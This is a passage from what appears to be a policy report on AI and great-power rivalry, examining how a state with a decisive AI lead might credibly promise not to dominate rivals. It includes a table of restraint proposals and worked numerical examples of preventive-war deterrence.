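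Katzke and Futerman are less convincing when they suggest that such an agreement might need little enforcement because rational states would see that cheating risks disaster. Several leaders in this report's nuclear cases misread their enemies or had other priorities. The argument also applies only to people who accept both assumptions. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that someone who expects AI to bring large but not decisive advantages can reject a race to superintelligence and still want chip controls. But Chinese officials who hear American senators talk about winning control of machine intelligence may not distinguish that position from support for a race.

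### Promising not to use a decisive lead

A leader could try to reassure its rivals that it would not use its lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might do this. They call the use of overwhelming AI to end another country's independence "trampling". They say the United States would offer this reassurance for its own benefit, to avoid being attacked, but they do not claim that reassurance is the best strategy.

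Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. The first, the power-shift problem, is that AI changes how well the promise restrains the government that makes it. A promise deters a government from dominating other countries if the government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would lose 50 in reputation and trade by breaking its promise. That is enough to deter it if it would gain only 30 from domination. If superintelligence raises the gain to 500, the same promise is almost no deterrent. The reputational loss may also shrink because other countries can no longer punish the United States.

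The type-shift problem is that the people making the promise may change. Voters might replace a restrained government with an aggressive one, or the same leaders might grow more ambitious once domination looked possible. America's withdrawal from the Iran agreement in 2018 shows how a new president can undo a predecessor's commitment. Anthropic's revision of its pause pledge under the same chief executive is a smaller example.

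Spending money on goodwill would not solve either problem. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state is just as willing as a restrained one to pay for a signal that prevents an attack. It has more to gain, since surviving until its AI is ready lets it dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore can't infer a state's intentions from the payment. A better method is to make trampling itself damaging to the aggressor or impossible.

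| Proposal | How it would restrain the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written into AI systems | The systems would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals can't check every system |
| More power for Congress | The president would have to consult it before a first strike | Voters might not punish a broken promise to an enemy |
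| Chips held abroad | The United States would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if it attacked | Their value might be trivial beside the gains from domination |
| Defensive-only weapons | They would fire only after an enemy attack, or never inside a rival's territory | Either side might deceive the sensors, or build other weapons |
| Automatic penalties | A first strike would cut power to important military data centres | A false alarm could disarm the country |

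The proposal on Congress also covers covert action. American law normally requires the president to inform congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation, but exceptions let him tell only a few leaders, or delay telling anyone. Patell and Guest suggest narrowing those exceptions. A public promise of restraint would mean little if the government could break it in secret. But rivals might take new rules for secret AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were coming, and launch the attack the rules were meant to prevent.

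Holding chips abroad would be a sharp change of policy. The plan works only if another country could take the chips, and Washington has spent four years trying to keep advanced chips out of places where it might lose control of them. Patell and Guest concede that the most demanding proposals are far outside what any American government would consider today.

Preventive war is easier to avoid if rivals doubt that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. To attack, a rival has to believe that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to trample others. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were trampled and 20 in a preventive war, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 per cent. If the rival is certain of the first two points, the United States must convince it that the chance of American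 aggression is below 20 per cent. If the rival instead gives those points probabilities of 50 and 60 per cent, and thinks aggression 80 per cent likely, the overall chance is 24 per cent and it attacks. Lowering its fear of aggression from 80 to 60 per cent brings the overall chance down to 18 per cent, and the rival does not attack.

Modest measures might achieve that much, especially if rivals expect to catch up and need reassurance only for a few years. But confident American talk about winning makes rivals think it more likely that the advantage is real, that the United States is about to get it, and that it intends to use it.
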